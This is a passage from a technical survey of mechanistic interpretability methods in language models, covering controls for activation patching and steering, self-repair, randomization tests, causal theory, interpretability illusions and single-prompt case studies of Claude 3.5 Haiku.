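Applying the same edit at another layer or token tests whether its location matters. Anthropic's researchers varied the token when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The other location has to be one where the edit could have worked. Patching a token before the second name in the John and Mary sentence would be useless as a control because it can never have an effect. A researcher who searches every layer and reports the best one should also repeat the result on newly sampled answers, since the search favours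 layers that did well by chance.

Testing an edit at several strengths can show that it works only when it is far larger than anything the model produces itself. The vectors that Shih and colleagues used were 77 times as long as the natural difference between correct and scrambled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural length, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. The large vectors changed the answers, but this is poor evidence that the model normally reaches those answers in the same way. Negative strengths help test whether a vector's direction matters. When Luo and colleagues reversed their vector, its average effect changed from 4.2 to −3.9, as one would expect if the direction mattered.

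The last control is an outcome that the edit should leave relatively unaffected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to derive such outcomes from their hypothesis. If a patch on the John and Mary sentence changes only which name the model ranks higher, the logit of "the" minus the logit of "a" should barely change. This unrelated outcome serves the same purpose as an untreated behaviour in a multiple-baseline design.

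An intervention sometimes changes unrelated outcomes. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three ability tests within a set limit, then checked both the steering effect and the losses on new questions. When the limit was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both checks, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. Settings that passed could still damage abilities that the three tests didn't measure.

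### Self-repair

An ablation can have a small effect because the component does little, or because later components make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues observed the latter, called self-repair, when they ablated the heads that copy the answer. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that whole layers can also compensate for one another.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through any later component. If the direct effect is 0.5 and ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair across several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token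 to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

Some self-repair occurs because the model divides its final activation by a measure of that activation's size before computing the logits. Ablating a head tends to make the activation smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. Self-repair also occurs when other components were already counteracting the ablated one. If an early component adds x to a logit and this causes a later one to subtract 0.7x, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to two heads that oppose the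 answer in this way.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does, and that self-repair consists entirely of later components opposing the signal from earlier ones. They gave four models true and false statements to judge, varied the strength of the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict, and measured how later components responded. The responses followed roughly straight lines, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would have produced a flat line and then a jump. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Their evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at one token, so their claim to have found a single explanation seems premature.

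Other recent work shows that an experiment can easily miss the parts of a model that compensate for an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were ablated raised this to 94%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the backup response in Pythia-410M grew gradually as the experimenters removed ten heads one after another.

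Hu and colleagues compare self-repair in language models with the recovery of song in zebra finches. Silencing one brain region suddenly disrupts a finch's song, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The finch's recovery takes time, so an experimenter can observe it, whereas a language model compensates within the same run, before the first measurement. An ablation on one prompt therefore measures the combined effect of removing the component and the model's compensation. A null result is weak evidence that the component does nothing, especially if the researcher ablated only that component. Because the amount of self-repair differs between prompts, the same ablation may have a large effect on another prompt.

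### The method of corruption and the score

A researcher who patches has to decide how to alter the comparison sentence. One method replaces a key word or phrase with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". Another keeps the word but adds random noise to the numbers that represent it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares the two on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. With noise, patching produced a clear peak around layer 16, which looks like where the model retrieves the fact. With word replacement, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. In the indirect-object task, the two methods identified different heads as important even when the same score was used.

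Replacing a word usually seems better than adding noise, because the model could plausibly encounter the altered sentence. Noise can break mechanisms unrelated to the question. In GPT-2 small, noise made one head that helps with the task look harmful.

The choice of score also affects how important a patch looks. If only the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" are considered, a patch that raises the logit difference from −3.2 to −2.2 raises the probability of "Mary" by 6 percentage points, while one that raises it from −0.5 to 0.5 adds 24 points. Both patches change the logit difference by the same amount, but the second looks four times as important when measured by probability. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several scores, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

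Ablation involves a similar choice of replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues place every choice on one scale. Take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and let m be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two and Δ the activation on the partner prompt minus the activation on the original. Replacing the original activation with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on one prompt and 3 on its partner. Setting it to zero on the first prompt gives a dose of −4, far beyond a swap. If the activations in another pair are 3 and −1, the same ablation gives a dose of only −0.5, so setting the neuron to zero is a quite different experiment in the two cases.

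### A randomization test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a steering vector makes a model's answers more cheerful on one prompt, "Describe a walk through your town". She samples eight pairs of answers, each in a new conversation with its own seed. In each pair, one answer is generated with the vector and one without, and a coin toss decides which comes first. A rater who doesn't know which is which scores every answer for cheerfulness from 0 to 100.

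| Pair | Edited run came | Unedited score | Edited score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 41 | 58 | 17 |
| 2 | First | 37 | 49 | 12 |
| 3 | First | 52 | 61 | 9 |
| 4 | Second | 44 | 66 | 22 |
| 5 | First | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| 6 | Second | 39 | 57 | 18 |
| 7 | Second | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| 8 | First | 43 | 54 | 11 |

If the edit made no difference, each coin toss would only determine which of two equivalent runs was labeled "edited". Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes, and only one of them gives that label to the higher-scoring run in every pair. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/256, or about 0.004. This calculation doesn't assume that the scores follow any particular distribution.

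The order of the runs doesn't affect the model, but other parts of the set-up may change between runs. A rater may become more generous during the afternoon, or a shared server may change its batch sizes. If the edited run always comes second, either change could look like an effect of the edit.

The researcher also has to choose her statistic in advance. If pair 5 had gone the other way by the same 5 points, the edit would have won seven of the eight pairs. Nine of the 256 outcomes are at least that good, so a test that counts wins would give p = 9/256, or 0.035. A test based on the average difference would give 2/256, or 0.008, because the one loss would also be the smallest difference.

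Greedy decoding would make the test meaningless, because all eight pairs would be copies of one pair and the formula would still return 0.004. She also wouldn't need a test, since any difference larger than rounding error would prove that the edit changed the answer. With sampling, a more demanding version of the test compares the steering vector with random vectors of equal length, to check whether its direction has a larger effect than random directions do.

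The result supports the claim that the edit makes answers to this prompt more cheerful. The test cannot show whether the edit works on other prompts, because a model in which the vector works on every prompt would produce the same table and p-value as one in which it works only on this prompt, provided the two respond identically here. As in the N-of-1 trials, more pairs would give a more precise estimate of θᵢ, here this prompt's own effect, but not of τ², the variation in effect between prompts.

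## What causal theory lets one successful intervention show

A single success refutes a claim that something never happens. For example, if a patch at the last token changes which name GPT-2 small prefers on one sentence, then it is false that no such patch can change the preference. A single failure refutes the claim that such a patch always works, but neither result shows how often it works.

One successful patch refutes the claim that the patch never changes the answer. It also refutes the claim that the model never reaches its answer through the mechanism being tested, but only if the patched run reaches its answer the same way an ordinary run does. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because later components may have compensated for the edit.

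### Singular and general causation

Philosophers distinguish singular causal claims, which are about particular events ("her smoking caused her cancer"), from general ones, which are about kinds of events ("smoking causes cancer"). In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume defined a cause partly by regularity, meaning that similar causes always have similar effects. On that definition, anyone who establishes a singular claim is also committed to a general one.

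In *Causality and Determination* (1971), Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the view that a causal claim about a single case depends on an exceptionless rule. Someone who catches a contagious disease after a single contact with a sick person can conclude that they caught it from that person, even though a doctor asked beforehand could have said only that they might catch it.

An event can cause an outcome in one case even though events of its kind usually make that outcome less likely. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970), Patrick Suppes discusses an example from Deborah Rosen in which a golf ball hits a branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting the branch caused the ball to go in, although hitting a branch generally makes that less likely. Similarly, a patch could make a model more likely to answer "Mary" on one sentence but less likely to give the right name on most others. Ellery Eells,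 in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), treated general causation as relative to a population, so a general claim is incomplete until it specifies the population. For a language model, this is the target population of inputs.

The obvious test of a singular causal claim is whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and David Lewis built a theory on this idea in *Causation* (1973). But the test can fail when there is a backup cause. Suppose two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it. Without that stone, the second would have broken the bottle anyway, so the test wrongly implies that the first stone didn't cause the break. Similarly, ablating the head that supplied a model's answer can leave the answer unchanged because backup heads take over.

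### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. The counterfactual case starts from a jailbreak, a prompt that got the model to comply.

| Rung | Question | What the answer supports | What it leaves open |
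|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | An observer can read refusal off this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change the rate of refusal? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this one jailbreak, which change would have produced a refusal? | The change would have produced a refusal on this run | Whether it would do so on other inputs |

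Joshi and colleagues require a structural model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others, for extending the counterfactual result to other inputs. Listing other inputs on which the researcher hopes for the same result is not enough.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in the logit difference over all sentences from a stated list of templates. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim covers, for example patches at the last token taken from sentences with the giver swapped. The equivalence class is the set of all hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently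 to a magnet.

For the John and Mary patch, the hypotheses "the last token carries the repeated name" and "the last token carries the position of the repeated name" begin in the same equivalence class. More patches of the same kind would not separate them. Wang and colleagues had to use further sentences, the equivalent of the magnet, to do so.

### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about a single prompt as largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". Medicine has this problem because once a patient has taken a drug, nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment without it. N-of-1 trials are one way to work around this. But a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with and without the edit, so it isn't obvious why the problem should apply to language models.

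Their own example helps to show where it does. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have answered if its layer 5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's recipe for such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from the observed run whatever background conditions produced it.
2. Action: set the variable to its new value.
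3. Prediction: work out the result while holding the background conditions fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step because it lacks the structural model needed for the other two. This seems too strict for questions about activations. When the weights and prompt are fixed and the model doesn't sample, the researcher already has every background condition and doesn't need to infer any. The network's code supplies the equations, so running the rest of the network after the patch carries out the prediction step and gives the answer, apart from rounding error.

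Sampling complicates the comparison slightly because the random draws become part of the background, so the researcher has to reuse them in the edited run. Once the edited answer differs by one token, the same random numbers apply to different text, and what counts as holding chance fixed becomes partly a matter of convention.

The objection is stronger when the counterfactual is about a concept. Take the claim "If the model hadn't recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied." No variable in the code is labelled "recognised as harmful", so the researcher must choose an edit to stand for the change. Several edits might qualify and give different results. The researcher must also decide what else stays fixed. After ablating a head, they can let the later heads respond or freeze them at their original values. Both experiments are easy to run, but they test different counterfactuals.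 Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open problem to determine when patching a transformer, the type of network that language models use, amounts to a proper counterfactual.

Their warning therefore applies to many claims about concepts, but much less to the claim that this edit would have changed this answer. A claim on a higher rung is also not necessarily broader. A counterfactual about one prompt is on the top rung, while an average effect over ten thousand prompts is one rung lower but gives far more information about the model's general behaviour.

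### Carrying a result to another population

Transportability is the part of causal theory that deals with moving a result from the population a researcher studied to a different one. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out the formal conditions in *External Validity* (2014). In a simple case, the populations differ only in how common some feature z is, and the effect of the intervention depends on z. The effect in the new population is then

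P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the values of z

Here do(x) means that the researcher carries out intervention x, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks the new population. The formula reweights the effect measured at each value of z by how often that value occurs in the new population.

Suppose a patch flips the model's preferred name in 95% of sentences that mention two people and 40% of sentences that mention three. A researcher who tested only two-person templates would report 95%. If 30% of sentences in the target population mention three people and the rest mention two, the expected flip rate for that population is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%.

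The calculation depends on two conditions. First, at each value of z, the patch must work equally often in both populations, so no other difference between them can affect how often it works. Second, the researcher must have measured the effect at every value of z that occurs in the target population. A single prompt covers only one value of z. Researchers also can't learn from it which features belong in z, because that requires prompts that differ in those features. Nobody has a complete list of these features for ordinary text, and it could be long.

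Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted these tools. They point to edits of a model's weights that change a stored fact, after which the model still gives the old answer when someone paraphrases the question. This is the sort of failure that occurs when researchers assume transportability without examining it. They leave for future research whether anyone can use such criteria to predict, before making an edit, which prompts it will extend to.

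### Causal relevance and causal role

Even if an intervention had the same effect on every sentence in the target population, it would not show how the model produces that effect. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from its causal role, the operation it performs. If ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary", that result is compatible with the head copying the name, directing another head to it, or suppressing the logit of a competing token.

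A mouse study described by Hu and colleagues shows how a second intervention can help explain the result of the first. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has prepared, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex fire in a way that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. This result alone could not show where the recovery came from. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggested that either half can maintain the activity alone and restore it in the other.

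A language model allows many possible interventions, but even a very thorough set of them may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", so its behaviour does not show which algorithm it uses.

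The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for Méloux and colleagues to run every possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly and, for each one, an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network's activations so that every intervention had the predicted effect. Both algorithms had such matches.

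The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four functions.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. The networks also had more capacity than their trivial task needed, and large language models may be more constrained. But the XOR network has only four possible pairs of inputs, apart from added noise, and the researchers tested them all. So testing the whole target population doesn't guarantee that only one mechanism fits the results. Later work has also found several circuits for a single task in language models.

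*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm if the match may use arbitrary non-linear functions of the activations. In its experiments, such matches predicted the effects of over 80% of interventions on untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear matches avoids this result but may miss information that a model stores non-linearly.

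### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even a linear search may produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. The debate about this concerns subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. Given a unit vector v, the researcher changes the activation's component along v to its value on another input and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds v automatically by optimising it until the patch changes the model's output as a hypothesis predicts.

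Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the danger with a network of three hidden units that copies its input. An input of x gives the hidden values (x, 0, x). The network multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results to get x. The output comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, because the network multiplies it by zero. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it were not.

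Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit differs between the inputs, so the component along this direction differs too. Patching this component raises both units by 2, and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the input, even though the patch did not change the third unit, the only one the network normally uses.

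Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, first inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 and then in the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Finding one in the MLP would be suspicious, because Wang and colleagues had seen no significant contribution from it. Each MLP in this model computes 3,072 internal numbers but outputs only 768, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on later computation. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where 100% would eliminate the model's preference.

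| Patch | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Running list after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a component that cannot itself influence the output, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on such a component. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual stream direction is faithful to the model's computation and the MLP direction is an illusion. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so the MLP result is not specific to one prompt. If their reading is correct, an intervention's effect can generalize across prompts and still be misleading about the mechanism.

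Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reproduced the main numbers in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* but objected to the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful one. Removing its disconnected part cut the effect of the patch to 20%, so by this test it would also count as an illusion.

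That calculation depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of the patch requires, restores the full effect, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction through the first two units then passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. Either way, the test fails to tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. They base their case on GPT-2, where the MLP and the running list are separate parts of the model.

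Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a patch to one component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself. This seems right about the size of the effect, but it does not show that the effect is an illusion.

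The reply is most persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and many directions could probably do that. A successful edit on one pair is then almost guaranteed, so it is very little evidence of how the model stores facts.

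Later work has made the disagreement easier to test. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), one of whom also co-wrote the reply, found that several common interventions produce activations unlike any the model computes on its own. The geometry makes this hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They add that the harm depends on the claim being made, since someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway the intervention used.

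In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a successful edit had depended on them. When they ran alignment searches with the easier-to-detect pathways in place, on a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. The distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour was worse than guessing at identifying these successes.

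In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from the search. Their detector is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The evidence so far suggests that optimised edits will use a hidden pathway if one exists. It is still unclear how often ordinary models contain one, and a researcher with one successful edit usually cannot tell whether their model does.

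### Individuals and populations

Psychologists call research idiographic if it describes one individual and nomothetic if it looks for generalizations about a population. Trott argues that interpretability research mostly has nomothetic aims, even though a typical study describes one model. A complete account of one individual is a good result and misleads only if readers take it for a result about the population.

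Trott treats each model as an individual, and his experiment shows that a finding can generalize across models in one respect but not in another. He took nine versions of each of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured them at sixteen points in training. In nearly all of them, the heads that attend to the preceding token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. But their location varied even among versions of the smallest model, with the heads forming in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so he did not establish that they serve the same function in each model.

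When the individual is a prompt, a researcher also has to decide in advance what must recur for a result to count as a success. On a second sentence, GPT-2 small might again identify the repeated name and suppress it, but with different heads. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms can stay fairly stable across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carry them out change. A researcher who repeats a patch at one fixed head would record the second sentence as a failure, while one who looks for the same operation anywhere in the model would record a success. They would therefore report different success rates for the same model and sentences.

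## Selected case studies of single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, largely one prompt at a time. Follow-up work on two of its examples, a question about Dallas and a couplet about a rabbit, shows how far the findings extend.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to help choose their interventions. These graphs are diagrams of how a model's parts contribute to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

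A single neuron in a multilayer perceptron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor unit for a diagram. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs from units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

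Substituting the transcoder for the perceptrons gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the perceptron's real output minus the transcoder's version. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph does not show what caused them.

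The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, which means that each head draws on each earlier position exactly as strongly as it did in the original run. They do the same with the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

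If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it. For example, the 18-layer model correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend.

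Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm typically removes 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so a researcher groups features with related meanings by hand and draws a simpler diagram of the groups. The groups are also more useful than single features for interventions. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) notes that changing one feature rarely changes the output much, because the transcoder splits a concept across several features.

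The graph describes only one prompt, because its error terms and attention patterns come from that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Even on that prompt, identical outputs do not show that the copy and the original use the same mechanism, because the error terms force the outputs to match however bad the transcoder is. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features inside the original model.

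Lindsey and colleagues' method holds the edited activations in place up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph, and this part of the test cannot fail. Checking the model's answer is a more serious test, and they regard it as the most important one. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

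### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. One ran from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin", and the other connected Dallas to Austin directly.

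Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected a group that promotes naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the group that promotes naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed that group directly, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

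They then took California features from the same sentence about Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento".

The experiment has a sound baseline, since the unedited run gives the same answer every time. It also has better controls than most, because each suppression serves as a control for the other. General damage to the model would probably have weakened both branches of the graph instead of one. Some of this selectivity may follow automatically from holding activations in place, so the changed answers are safer evidence.

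The strength of the interventions is less reassuring. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, but features in this transcoder are never negative on their own, so the edit does more than remove Texas from the computation. Swaps also needed stronger interventions when the new features represented a place that was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. This could be a real limit of the kind that systematic replication is meant to find, but a strong enough intervention might produce many answers regardless of the mechanism. In another study, they had to inject features at six times their natural strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym.

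The swaps with other places replicate the result with different inserted features, but always in the sentence about Dallas. Together, the experiments make a good case that the model reaches "Austin" in this sentence partly by inferring Texas and partly by a more direct route. They do not show how often it infers an intermediate step like this in other sentences.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the second study, the model received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation, in which the model waits until the end of the line to pick a word that fits both the rhyme and the meaning.

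To test whether location mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature, one token at a time. The edit changed the final word only when made at the line break. This is a fair control for the injection, which could have worked at other tokens, but a weaker one for the suppression, because the suppressed features were inactive there.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suit an ending such as "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines that led to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They sampled 500 lines for each version of the experiment, which gives a good measure of how the edit changes the outcome for this one couplet.

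The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model's line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. That would be 35 lines out of 50 if they tried each word once in each poem. Few of these lines would have ended in either word without the injection, so it clearly had an effect. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme.

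This is a direct test on new prompts, which the Dallas study lacked. The 70% measures how often the model ends a line with a word that the researchers put in, not how often it chooses a word in advance by itself. The nearest figure for that is the share of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word, which was about half. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned at all. The true share among the poems they investigated could therefore be anywhere from about half to all.

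### Selected successes

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present are successes, which they call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Giving the success rate is more candid than presenting successes alone, but a consecutive case series would also describe the failures.

Their wording is not always so careful. In the introduction, they write that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally. This is a claim about how often the model does so, which a set of chosen successes cannot support.

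The researchers defend their approach by arguing that the hardest part is often thinking of the right hypothesis. Simpler tools can test whether a model stores a rhyme at the line break, but only once someone suspects that it does. The rabbit study is a good example, since its result contradicted what the researchers expected. They report that many of their other findings surprised them too, but acknowledge that they did not preregister their guesses or run a blinded comparison. This seems a reasonable defence of picking interesting prompts to find hypotheses, though estimating how often a hypothesis is true requires a representative sample.

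They also describe the generality they detect as a lower bound. A transcoder may split one concept into several features, so two prompts can use the same mechanism and still have different features in their graphs. Pruning can also hide similarities. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

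Sometimes a mechanism found on one prompt is also active in unexpected contexts. While studying the prompt "36+59", Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the next number was likely to end in 5. In one citation, the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

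These examples support the view that counting shared features understates how widely the model reuses its mechanisms. But selecting prompts on which the method worked tends to raise the success rate, so the examples do not show that the rate on selected prompts is a lower bound for the rate on all prompts.

### Two-step recall on more prompts

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model. They have used open models and different prompts instead, so when a result fails to recur, either change could be responsible. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations.

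*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) expanded the Dallas question into 50 questions about state capitals and traced a circuit for each in Llama 3.1 8B. It used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so a transcoder could not have created the intermediate step. In *ADAG*, the same team (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling of neurons, ran the system on all 50 questions, and set groups of neurons to zero to see what changed.

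On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group related to Dallas and Texas cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that promotes the first token of a capital's name made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect when zeroed alone.

This is close to what happened in Haiku, though with a weaker intervention. "Austin" remained the most likely answer after the first edit, perhaps because the model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin or because other components compensated. Arora and colleagues traced every question but give complete intervention results for only three prompts, so the causal evidence covers far fewer questions than the tracing.

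Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, went further by writing 100 questions for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Half had a US state as the intermediate step and half had a country. A language model read short descriptions of the features in each graph and sorted the features into groups. It found a group for the right state or country in 97 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found that the language model had missed the relevant features in two, while the third had none.

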